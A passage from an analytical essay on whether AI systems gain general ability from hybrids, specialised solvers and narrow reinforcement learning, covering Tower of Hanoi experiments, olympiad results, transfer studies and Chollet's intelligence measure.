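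*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is a trivial decision. It reports preliminary tests in which several of the same models wrote a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, with very high accuracy. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismisses a widely shared reply, apparently the *Comment*, as an error-ridden joke written by an AI. But he has also cited another group's finding that models do much better on such puzzles when they can run code. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that the Apple researchers included some unsolvable puzzles. These must have been river crossings, since the Tower of Hanoi can always be solved.

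The models may have known the method despite their early errors. A model that got each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete all 255 moves only about 8 per cent of the time. The experiment does show that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text. Computers carry out long procedures well, so a language model that can run a program can handle many more disks than it could otherwise.

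However, adding disks does not create a new kind of problem. The language model still had to recognise the puzzle and write the right program, and introductory programming courses have used that program for decades. Success with 15 disks is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve puzzles that nobody has published a program for.

### A robot arm with four blocks

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested π0, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot arm movements. The task was a simulated version of Towers of Hanoi, with blocks for disks and three areas on a table for pegs. They trained one copy of π0 to play the whole game from the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". A second copy received a correct plan, one step at a time. Both trained on 300 runs of the three-block puzzle, half of them complete games.

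The hybrid system used neural networks to locate the blocks and move the arm, and a classical planner to choose the moves. It learned from only 50 demonstrations of picking up and placing blocks, none of which showed a complete game. None of the systems had been trained with four blocks.

| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at moving one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
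| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy used in training, in megajoules | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

Much of the difference between 95 and 34 per cent may come from how reliably each system makes single moves, rather than from the planner. A three-block game takes seven moves. If failures were independent, a system that succeeds at 87 per cent of single moves would complete seven in a row about 38 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds at 99 per cent would do so about 93 per cent of the time. Both figures are close to the measured ones. The calculation is rough because π0's failures clustered early in the game, but Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of its failures to inaccurate movements. One setting in π0's standard training script was wrong for their data, though they report that correcting it did not change the overall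 pattern.

A solver's answer helps a learner only if the learner can carry it out. The copy of π0 with a correct plan is the clearest evidence that planning was not the only difficulty. In the four-block game, the first block has to go to the middle area. Both copies usually tried to take it to the right, as in the three-block game, even though one had the correct instruction.

GPT-5 can also produce plans without a classical planner. When Duggan and colleagues gave it the rules and pictures of the start and goal, it produced an optimal plan in 84 per cent of 50 trials and an invalid one in the rest. They did not combine GPT-5's plans with the hybrid's arm controllers, a test that would have shown how much the classical planner added.

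The planning rules came from a method that Lorang, Lu and colleagues had developed earlier in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*. A person demonstrates a skill, such as moving a block, and gives it a label. Each demonstration links a picture of the situation beforehand to one of the situation afterwards. The person also points out which pictures show the same situation, so the demonstrations join up into a map of possible moves. A solver then looks for the simplest set of planning rules that would produce exactly that map.

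The solver could infer from the map that a large block can't go on a small one, so nobody had to write that down. The rules also helped with the movements by identifying which blocks mattered for each step, so the controller for that step received only the positions of those blocks. Removing the symbolic part would therefore damage the movements as well as the plan.

But people decided what counted as one skill and which situations were the same, so in Geffner's terms they had already segmented the world into tasks before the solver started. The method also assumes that the map is complete and free of errors, while π0 received no such map.

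Marcus welcomed the experiment as support for hybrids, but he concedes that this hybrid is "purpose-built" and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires. Other researchers have made some progress towards that with general-purpose models. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot system that interprets requests as loose as "Build something tall using these blocks" and completed the Tower of Hanoi in repeated trials. It is also a hybrid, because it keeps an explicit record of the objects and how they relate to each other.

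### Models that write their own solvers

A language model can also write a new solver instead of calling an existing one. Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *REACOMP*, tested this mainly on puzzles where the task is to find a series of text replacements that turns every example input into its output. The order of the replacements matters. Replacing "ab" with "c" and then "cc" with "d" turns "abc" into "d", but the opposite order turns it into "cc".

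A language model tried about 100 of these puzzles, and Naik and colleagues kept its written reasoning, including failed attempts. They gave this record to a coding agent, a language model that can write, run and revise programs. The agent looked for strategies and common mistakes in the record, wrote a solver in Python, and improved it by running it on the same puzzles and checking the results with a verifier. The finished solver runs without any language model. If it fails on a puzzle, the system can use a language model instead.

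The harder of two tests has 1,216 puzzles that need up to 20 replacements.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost, including building any solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, best of 32 attempts | 68.4% | $57.83 |
| Coding agent working on each puzzle separately | 24.9% | about $224 |
| One solver written by the same agent | 74.7% | $0.85 |
| Seven solvers together | 84.7% | $7.11 |
| Seven solvers, then the language model | 85.8% | $19.89 |

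The coding agent did much better by writing one solver than by tackling the puzzles one at a time. Part of its success came from having a record of the other language model's reasoning, since a solver it wrote without that record solved only 24.8 per cent. Luck also played a part, since solvers from repeated runs with the same record scored between 51.8 and 74.7 per cent, and the table shows the best one.

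The gain in accuracy was limited to long problems. On an easier test, with at most five replacements, adding the seven solvers raised the language model's score only from 93.8 to 93.9 per cent, but cut the text it had to produce by about a third. On the hard test, the language model scored below 47 per cent on puzzles needing 14 to 17 replacements, while the solvers scored between 55 and 70 per cent. As with the Tower of Hanoi, the solvers mainly let the system solve longer versions of a kind of problem it could already handle.

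Naik and colleagues then tested the solvers, with their code unchanged, on real data from historical linguistics, which the solvers had not been written for. The task was to find the sound changes that turn words in an ancestral language into words in a descendant. Most of the solvers did well. Two scored about 70 per cent each and the solvers together scored 80.1 per cent, but one scored only 4 per cent.

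These figures overstate how much the solvers discovered about language. When Naik and colleagues required compact sets of rules, accuracy fell to about 30 per cent. Linguists want a rule that covers many words, such as the change from "p" to "f" that separates English "father" from Latin "pater". But the verifier checked only whether the words came out right, so a solver could also satisfy it with a long list of replacements that each repaired one or two words. Such a list fits the examples, but there is little reason to expect it to work on new words.

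In this experiment, a general language model that can program produced the specialised solvers. It used the same method to write one for text replacement and one for a test of logical rules about trains, though neither solver could have written the other. Newell's group had a similar experience when their attempt at a general system led to a language for writing expert systems. Solvers may still contribute to general models, since verifiers can also supply training signals. But once a general model exists, it can produce narrow solvers with few resources, at least where it has a restricted formal language and a fast, exact verifier. Naik and colleagues leave open whether their method works without those.

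### Who makes the problem well-structured?

People supplied the formal language, the verifier and the puzzles in that experiment. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that such contributions are the hard part of solving a problem, and that AI researchers tend to overlook them. He relies on Herbert Simon's 1973 distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as chess or the Tower of Hanoi, has a starting state, a goal, a set of possible moves and a definite test of whether a solution is right. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these. Roitblat's example is climate change, where people disagree about what to solve and can't easily tell whether an action has brought a solution closer.

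He argues that AI has succeeded only with well-structured problems, and that when researchers seem to have solved an ill-structured one, they have usually simplified it first. He describes a program for Bongard problems, in which the solver has to say what feature six drawings share that six others lack. Its developer turned this open-ended question into a multiple-choice one, so that the program only had to choose which of two pictures matched a group, and trained it on a million images made from 24 basic kinds of shape.

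Roitblat calls this reliance on people "anthropogenic debt". The human contributions he lists for modern language models include the training data, the design of the network, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. The only machine contribution he lists is the adjustment of the network's parameters during training. He concludes that a general intelligence would have to create its own representations and its own ways of judging solutions.

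How a problem is formulated affects how hard it is to solve, which supports part of his argument. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners from a chequered board with 64 squares and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the other 62. A program could try one arrangement after another. But each domino covers one red and one black square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement can work. Once someone has thought of counting colours, the program no longer needs to search.

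But his list of machine contributions is too short, because it leaves out what a model does after training. A trained language model that reads about the dinner and writes the constraints has formulated that puzzle, regardless of who designed its network. If all the help it received in training counts against it, a person's schooling should count against them too. Song and Cohen's system writes formulations that used to require an expert. Naik and colleagues' coding agent had to choose a way of searching, and separate runs produced quite different algorithms.

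Roitblat could reply that the training data contained many similar formulations, so the models are only repeating what people have worked out. This probably explains the program for the Tower of Hanoi. It is less convincing for Corrêa and colleagues' newly generated planning tasks, where disguising the names made little difference to Gemini's results. Those tasks were well-structured, though, so the results don't show that Gemini can structure a problem.

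His argument is stronger about the choice of goal. Suppose the host had only asked for a seating plan that would make the evening go well. A language model could do much of the structuring by asking who has quarrelled, suggesting that those people sit apart, and writing the constraints. But no solver could determine whether separating them matters more than putting shy guests beside talkative ones, and the host might not know until the evening was over. In all the experiments described here, people had already decided what would count as success.

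### Marcus's case for hybrids

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need symbolic programs to reason reliably. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that events have proved him right, using "neurosymbolic" for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs. OpenAI had let its models run Python code, and xAI's 2025 results showed that Grok 4 scored much higher on a difficult exam when it could use tools. He also argues that extra training alone is bringing smaller and smaller gains.

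Marcus goes further in a later essay, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, which discusses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Leaked source code revealed that the program around the language model includes a 3,167-line file, much of it ordinary if-then rules. Marcus argues that this explains why the product works: "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

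He is right that these systems are hybrids, by his definition and by the one used here, and the scores with and without tools are evidence that tools help. But nearly all software contains if-then rules, so their presence in Claude Code doesn't show how much they contribute. Measuring that would take an ablation, such as running the same language model with much simpler software around it, or an older model inside the same software, and the essay includes neither.

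Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element to a neural network is "probably a mistake", because systems that rely on learning and computing power have repeatedly overtaken those that rely on human insight. His objection applies less to a Python interpreter, which contains no human insight about the problem at hand. The magazine also reports that most members of a large AI association thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, but a survey of opinion can't settle the question.

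A better reply to Marcus is to accept that these systems are hybrids and examine where their breadth comes from. Python interpreters, planners and constraint solvers existed long before language models could use them, and none could interpret a description of a dinner party. Cyc's reasoning engine was available to GPT-3, but GPT-3 couldn't write usable statements for it. On Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks, language models without any tools went from solving none to rivalling the best planner. In these cases, the range of problems grew because the language model had improved.

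How much of the credit belongs to the tool also depends on which tool it is. Belle and Marcus note in passing that people may disagree about whether adding a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a SAT solver. A SAT solver has its own method of finding an answer, so the language model only has to state the problem correctly. An interpreter is more general because it can run a program for almost any kind of problem, but the language model must also supply the method.

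## Does training on narrow problems make a general model broader?

A language model doesn't change when it calls a solver, but training it on a verifier's scores might also improve it on other problems. Contests are a good first place to look for this effect, because specialised systems and more general models have attempted the same contest problems.

### Two systems at a programming contest

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. In 2024 it had six problems, each divided into separately scored subtasks. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, compares two of the company's systems on these problems. One is o1-ioi, which OpenAI built for the contest from its first reasoning model, o1. The other is o3, a later general model.

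OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. It also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit, since the rules allowed only 50 submissions per problem:

1. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model wrote further programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether an input obeyed the rules of the subtask. The system kept 256 inputs that at least 75 per cent of the checkers accepted.
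3. The system ran the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped together those that always gave the same output.
4. It scored each group using a learned estimate of quality and the results of the tests, with a penalty for every program it had already submitted from that group. OpenAI tuned the weights on earlier contests.
5. It submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

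Grouping helps because correct programs must agree with each other, while wrong ones often fail in different ways.

o3 had no such procedure. It wrote 1,024 solutions per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. The table also gives ratings from simulated contests on Codeforces, a programming competition website.

| | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points, out of 600 |
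|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1,807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the selection procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, so it had already written many of the programs it needed. Its procedure for selecting which programs to submit gained 57 points over random choice, just over a quarter of what perfect selection would have gained.

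o3 did some of this checking unprompted. When it couldn't easily verify a fast program, it often wrote a slow one that tried every possibility, then compared their outputs on small inputs. OpenAI reports that such strategies emerged from reinforcement learning.

The comparison is not an ablation, however, because o3 also had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version that attempted the IOI problems had trained on more recent data. The results show that a model with more training could do without o1-ioi's procedure. The procedure might still have helped o3, but the paper gives no score for o3 with it.

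According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025), OpenAI entered several general-purpose models together in the 2025 programming contest and did not train a special model for it. The best of them had recently reached the gold-medal standard in the mathematical olympiad, and OpenAI used it without modification.

Other groups still use hand-designed procedures to improve the results of weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated many programs with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Their system grouped the programs by behaviour, ranked them and submitted them in turn, much as o1-ioi had done, and reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes training models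 specifically for such contests and then having them revise their programs repeatedly.

### Olympiad mathematics in ordinary language

An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, it worked directly from the official wording of the problems and finished within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's model solved the same five problems, according to a blog post with the same title by Willison (2025).

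Google DeepMind gave Gemini extra reinforcement learning with theorem-proving data, a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. This version was more general than AlphaProof because it could read and write ordinary language, but it was not the public model. *MathArena* (2025) tested publicly available models on the same problems, and they all scored below 40 per cent.

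In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their models had achieved full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The investor Deedy Das said that four other models had achieved full marks in his own test. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) adds that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked those answers, although one of the four models was from Anthropic.

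| Year | System | Score, out of 42 | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Graders chosen by OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents, in Das's test |

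Official marking covers only the proofs. Luong and Lockhart say the IMO's review did not validate their system or the model behind it. Even where the score is official, therefore, the accounts of how the developers trained these systems and how much help the systems had during the contest are company claims.

These contests show that a model can reach the top level without a formal language or a selection procedure designed for the contest, but not that training on contest problems made the models broader. OpenAI's model did well in both mathematics and programming, but it may have trained on both.

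### What "The Bitter Lesson" says

People often explain results like these with Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation are the most effective in the end. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed, so building in human knowledge of a subject looks like the best way to improve a program. Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but says that over a slightly longer period progress from it levels off and methods that can use the extra computation overtake it.

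Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale in this way without limit. He credits Deep Blue's victory to "massive, deep search", and says that attempts to avoid search in Go by using human knowledge proved irrelevant or worse. He objects to building in human knowledge, such as hand-written knowledge of the vocal tract in speech recognition. He thinks researchers should build in only methods for discovering how to represent things like space or objects, and not even simple representations of them.

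Sutton's chess example supports his lesson less clearly than he suggests, because Deep Blue also relied on extensive hand-written chess knowledge. The lesson is also hard to refute, because he doesn't specify how long the short term lasts. HAGeo solved more geometry problems than AlphaGeometry by using hand-written rules for adding points, but Sutton could reply that a learned system will overtake it later.

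The change from o1-ioi to o3 fits Sutton's essay fairly well. OpenAI still generated many candidate solutions, and o3 still tested programs, but people no longer wrote such detailed instructions for choosing among the candidates. AlphaProof's tree search and reinforcement learning are also methods that Sutton favours. However, his argument is about how to become good at a task, and following it doesn't guarantee that skill in one subject will carry over to another. AlphaZero relied on search and learning almost alone, and each of its trained networks could play only one game.

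### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rule-based or verifier-based rewards as the dominant way to improve language models' mathematical and logical reasoning. A common version is GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward r of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attempt i then gets a score, called its advantage:

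A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and that of the failed ones less probable. It treats every part of an attempt alike, so a pointless detour in a successful solution is reinforced as much as the decisive idea.

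If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. When only correct answers earn rewards, the model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves some of the time.

Nobody has to write out solutions for this kind of training, so developers can use as much computation as they can afford, but they do need problems with checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* points out that most of this research also tests models in checkable subjects. High scores on such tests are weak evidence of improvement in other subjects.

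### Mathematics and everything else

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics alone and tested it on other tasks. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters, and used about 47,000 problems.

Huan and colleagues trained one copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example texts. The examples were a larger model's worked solutions, kept only if the answer was correct. They trained another copy with GRPO, in which the model attempted each problem 16 times and was rewarded for correct answers. The table gives scores in per cent.

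| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning, multiple choice | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health care exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
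| Questions in a conversation about a text | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Recognising made-up facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score in the table. Supervised fine-tuning raised the science and planning scores but lowered all the other non-mathematics scores, some of them by a lot.

Some of these scores probably measure whether the model answered in the expected form. The original model scored 10.7 per cent on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing would give even with nine options per question. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so the rise to 65.4 per cent can't all be due to better planning. Similarly, guessing whether a statement is factual or made up should be right about half the time, so the score of 2.3 per cent after supervised fine-tuning suggests that the marking program couldn't use most of the answers.

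Huan and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared the wording of the trained models' answers with the words the original model would most likely have used. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning added words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a mathematics problem. This habit could ruin a model's score even if the model had lost no knowledge.

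Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. They divide the gain on each test by the original score, average the results for a group of tests, divide that by the average for mathematics and multiply by 100. This gives heavy weight to tests with low starting scores. After reinforcement learning, the relative gains outside mathematics were 511 per cent for planning, 37 for programming, 35 for science and 7 for the health care exams. Planning therefore accounts for most of the reasoning index, although its starting score is the hardest to interpret. Huan and colleagues also report an average of 60.0 for these four tests, but the four scores average 51.0. The gains of 11 points in programming and 15 in science are better evidence of transfer.

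The researchers also compared 15 other models, most of which other groups had trained. All nine trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The worst of these, S1.1-7B, also got worse at reasoning outside mathematics. Of the six trained with reinforcement learning, five improved on the tests that need little reasoning and one, DAPO-Qwen-32B, got slightly worse. This comparison is less fair than the controlled experiment because seven of the nine models with supervised fine-tuning started from versions that could already follow instructions well, so they had more of this ability to lose, while all six with reinforcement learning started from base models.

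The controlled experiment is good evidence that narrow training can help outside its own subject, at least for one model. It also suggests that the training method matters, but the two copies learned from different text as well. One learned from another model's text and the other from its own attempts, so the damage may come from imitating an unfamiliar style rather than from supervised training itself.

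### Puzzles and games

Mathematics is already broad, and scientists and programmers use it all the time. Puzzles and games are a harder test of whether narrow training makes a model broader, because their particular rules are useless elsewhere.

*Logic-RL* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. It reported relative gains of 125 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics contest on which the model's score started low, and 38 per cent on the AMC, an easier contest. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) trained a model on seven puzzle games for different kinds of reasoning, such as spatial manipulation and deducing sequences, and also tested it on mathematics.

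*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) notes that both projects mainly gave their models one attempt per problem, on mathematics no harder than the 2024 AIME. It describes a stricter experiment, in which a 7-billion-parameter model received supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on constraint puzzles alone. The reinforcement learning improved results on hard mathematics beyond those from fine-tuning, but it also created a trade-off between the depth of the model's reasoning and its ability to recover from mistakes. A bonus for unusual reasoning reduced this trade-off and added another 7 percentage points to pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

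*Play to Generalize* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text, on simple arcade games such as Snake. The model then did better on Atari games it had not practised and on tests of reasoning about pictures, without losing its general visual abilities. Training on two games helped more than training on either alone. The paper's hypothesis is that the games teach skills such as spatial understanding and planning a sequence of steps.

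*Stratagem* (2026) warns that training a model only on who wins a game gives it no way to separate reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work only in that game. Its method adds a reward for reasoning that looks abstract, and the paper reports substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. The use of this extra reward suggests that skills learned through plain self-play do not reliably transfer to other tasks.

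Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) found clear limits to transfer even within mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models on particular types of problem. The models improved on harder problems of the same types, but improved much less on problems that combined two skills they had practised separately, and little or not at all on problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy.

Positive results were probably more likely to be published, since few people would write a paper reporting that training on Snake did not improve a model. Most of the tests are also fairly similar to the training tasks. Constraint puzzles and contest problems both provide all the information the solver needs, reward long chains of careful steps, and have one correct answer. Improvement on one after training on the other is real transfer, but weak evidence that the model would get better at an ill-structured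 problem such as running an exams office.

### Was the ability already there?

All these models were broad before the narrow training. They had learned from enormous collections of text that included mathematics, programs and discussions of puzzles. Practice on puzzles might teach a model something new about reasoning, or lead it to use abilities it already had, for instance by working more slowly and checking its answers.

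A good deal of evidence supports the second explanation. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed their model very little. In its answer to one mathematics question, only 15 tokens (words or parts of words) ranked differently than they would have in the original model, compared with 390 after supervised fine-tuning. A few changes at decisive points could still produce a new kind of solution, but they look more like redirection than new knowledge.

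In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were correct. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when rewards depended on correctness. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, but the training had made the model much more likely to reason by writing out computer code, which worked well for it and which it had already done in 65 per cent of its answers before training. Random rewards often did little for models from other families. Many transfer experiments, including those of Huan and colleagues and *Play to Generalize*, use Qwen models, so their results may not hold for other models.

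Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared training across six subjects. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text they learn from, even when trained on a different subject. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables are less common in that text, and models improved substantially at them only when trained on them directly. We would expect this pattern if narrow training mostly brings out what a model has already learned.

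Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* interprets Gemini's gold-medal performance similarly. It argues that earlier public models already had much of the "raw material" for solving such problems, and that Deep Think put it to use.

*REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of problem generators with automatic checkers, offers some evidence for new abilities. The paper trains a model on some tasks in a subject and tests it on others from the same subject. In games, the score rose from zero to 3.3 per cent, which the paper interprets as an entirely new capability. But a score of zero doesn't mean the model could never succeed, since a model with a 0.1 per cent chance on each problem would fail all of 100 single attempts about 90 per cent of the time.

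Repeated attempts make such rare successes visible. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts will solve it at least once in 32 attempts about 48 per cent of the time. If training raises its success rate to 20 per cent, the model becomes ten times as reliable on a problem it could already sometimes solve. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared several models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of attempts. Training had made the models more reliable while somewhat narrowing the range of solutions they tried. The gain in pass@32 from rewarding unusual reasoning suggests that training can partly avoid this narrowing.

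Greater reliability still makes the trained model more general by the working definition, because it handles more problems for someone who asks once and can't check the answer. But much of that gain is then due to the broad training that came first. AlphaZero's networks started from random numbers, so their training had no other abilities to bring out, and they stayed narrow.

### An experiment that would separate the two

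To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control what a model learns before the narrow training begins. They could train two networks of the same design from scratch on the same text, but remove everything about one subject, such as probability, from the second network's text. Both networks would then get the same reinforcement learning on grid puzzles and take a probability test before and after it. The test would have to explain the basic ideas so that the second network wouldn't fail just because it didn't know the terms.

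If only the first network improved, the puzzles had probably brought out something it had learned from the text about probability. If both improved by similar amounts, the puzzles had helped with something that didn't depend on that text, though it could still be a general habit learned from the rest of the text, such as checking each step. To test for that, the researchers could also train a network on text with very little step-by-step reasoning.

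Researchers would also need control copies that received random rewards, or rewards just for giving answers in the right form. Otherwise they might mistake better formatting for better reasoning, which is a risk with Huan and colleagues' planning scores. Before the puzzle training, each network should attempt every test problem hundreds of times, so that rare successes show up. The experiment would be expensive at the scale of current models. Small networks would make it affordable, but they might not transfer what they learn as large ones do.

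### Chess lessons

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people for more than a century. They distinguish near transfer, between similar tasks, from far transfer, between tasks with little in common. Chess is a popular test because many people believe it teaches children to think.

In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. On average, the lessons raised scores in mathematics, reading and other cognitive tests by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest gain. But almost none of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the gain might have come from the novelty or the extra attention. In a trial in England published the same year, researchers randomly assigned 100 primary schools to have chess lessons or not. A year after about 30 hours of lessons, the children taught chess did no better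 in mathematics than the others.

Expert chess players' skill is also closely tied to chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players a board and asked them to reconstruct it. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but hardly any more when the pieces were placed at random. The master had learned to recognise chess patterns but had not acquired a better memory in general.

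Language models seem to gain more from puzzles than children gain from chess, but the comparison is uneven. The models practise by writing out their reasoning and then take tests that require the same kind of writing, often straight after training. The children practised on a board and took a written test a year later. They had also spent years at school learning to answer exam questions, which a base model may not yet do reliably. The puzzle experiments would be closer to the chess trials if the models could already answer in the right form and were compared with models that had practised something else.

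## Can a test tell general ability from a solver built for the test?

Studies of transfer in children and language models rely on tests of an ability other than the one trained. Roitblat argues that no such test can reveal how a system found its answers. A system that reasons in a general way would pass a good test, but so might one whose method works only on that test. Concluding from a pass that a system reasons generally is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Roitblat mentions Douglas Hofstadter, who argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence. Narrow programs such as Deep Blue later won without it.

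Examiners also infer general ability from people's test scores, but they can rely on what people have in common. Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon, who designed tests for Paris schools in the early twentieth century, looked for signs of intelligence that were easy to mark, such as language skills and memory. These signs are misleading if a child grew up with another language or has practised for the test. Roitblat cites the College Board's figure that 20 hours of practice adds 115 points to a score on the SAT, the American university admissions test. A language model may have trained on far more past questions than anyone could study in 20 hours.

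Roitblat is right that a pass doesn't prove anything about the method, but it can still be evidence of general ability. Suppose a general system has a 90 per cent chance of passing some test. If a system built for the test also has a 90 per cent chance, a pass doesn't change the odds that the system is general. If the specialised system has a 10 per cent chance, a pass multiplies those odds by nine. Test designers therefore look for problems that nobody can prepare a system for. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed also taking the preparation into account.

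### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes intelligence from skill. A developer can make a program highly skilled at any task by building in enough knowledge or arranging enough practice, so skill alone is a poor guide to how well the program would cope with something new. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. To measure how much information a solution contains, he uses the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Without some of its weights and averages, his formula for a single task is:

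efficiency = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system has before practice. Experience is the relevant information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the best solution to the practice problems would leave unexplained, so it is close to zero when the test repeats the practice. The system's intelligence is its average efficiency over the tasks in the range.

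Suppose programs A and B each solve 80 per cent of a set of grid puzzles. A's developers gave it a large library of suitable operations and thousands of similar puzzles to practise on. B started with a few basic notions, such as objects and counting, and practised on a handful of puzzles unlike those in the test. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| | Program A | Program B |
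|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Efficiency | 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.2 |

The programs have equal scores, but B is more than 13 times as efficient.

Nobody can calculate such figures for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given solution, and few developers disclose all their training data. The formula is mainly useful as a list of what a fair test should control.

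It is also debatable whether learning efficiency is the right thing to measure. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) argues that a more intelligent system, in Chollet's sense, is also more general, because it can acquire a broader range of skills. That holds only if the range of tasks is broad to begin with, since a program could learn board games very efficiently and be unable to learn anything else. A system that already had every skill would do badly on Chollet's measure, even though it would still be useful for practical tasks such as timetabling exams.

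### Equal scores, different ranges

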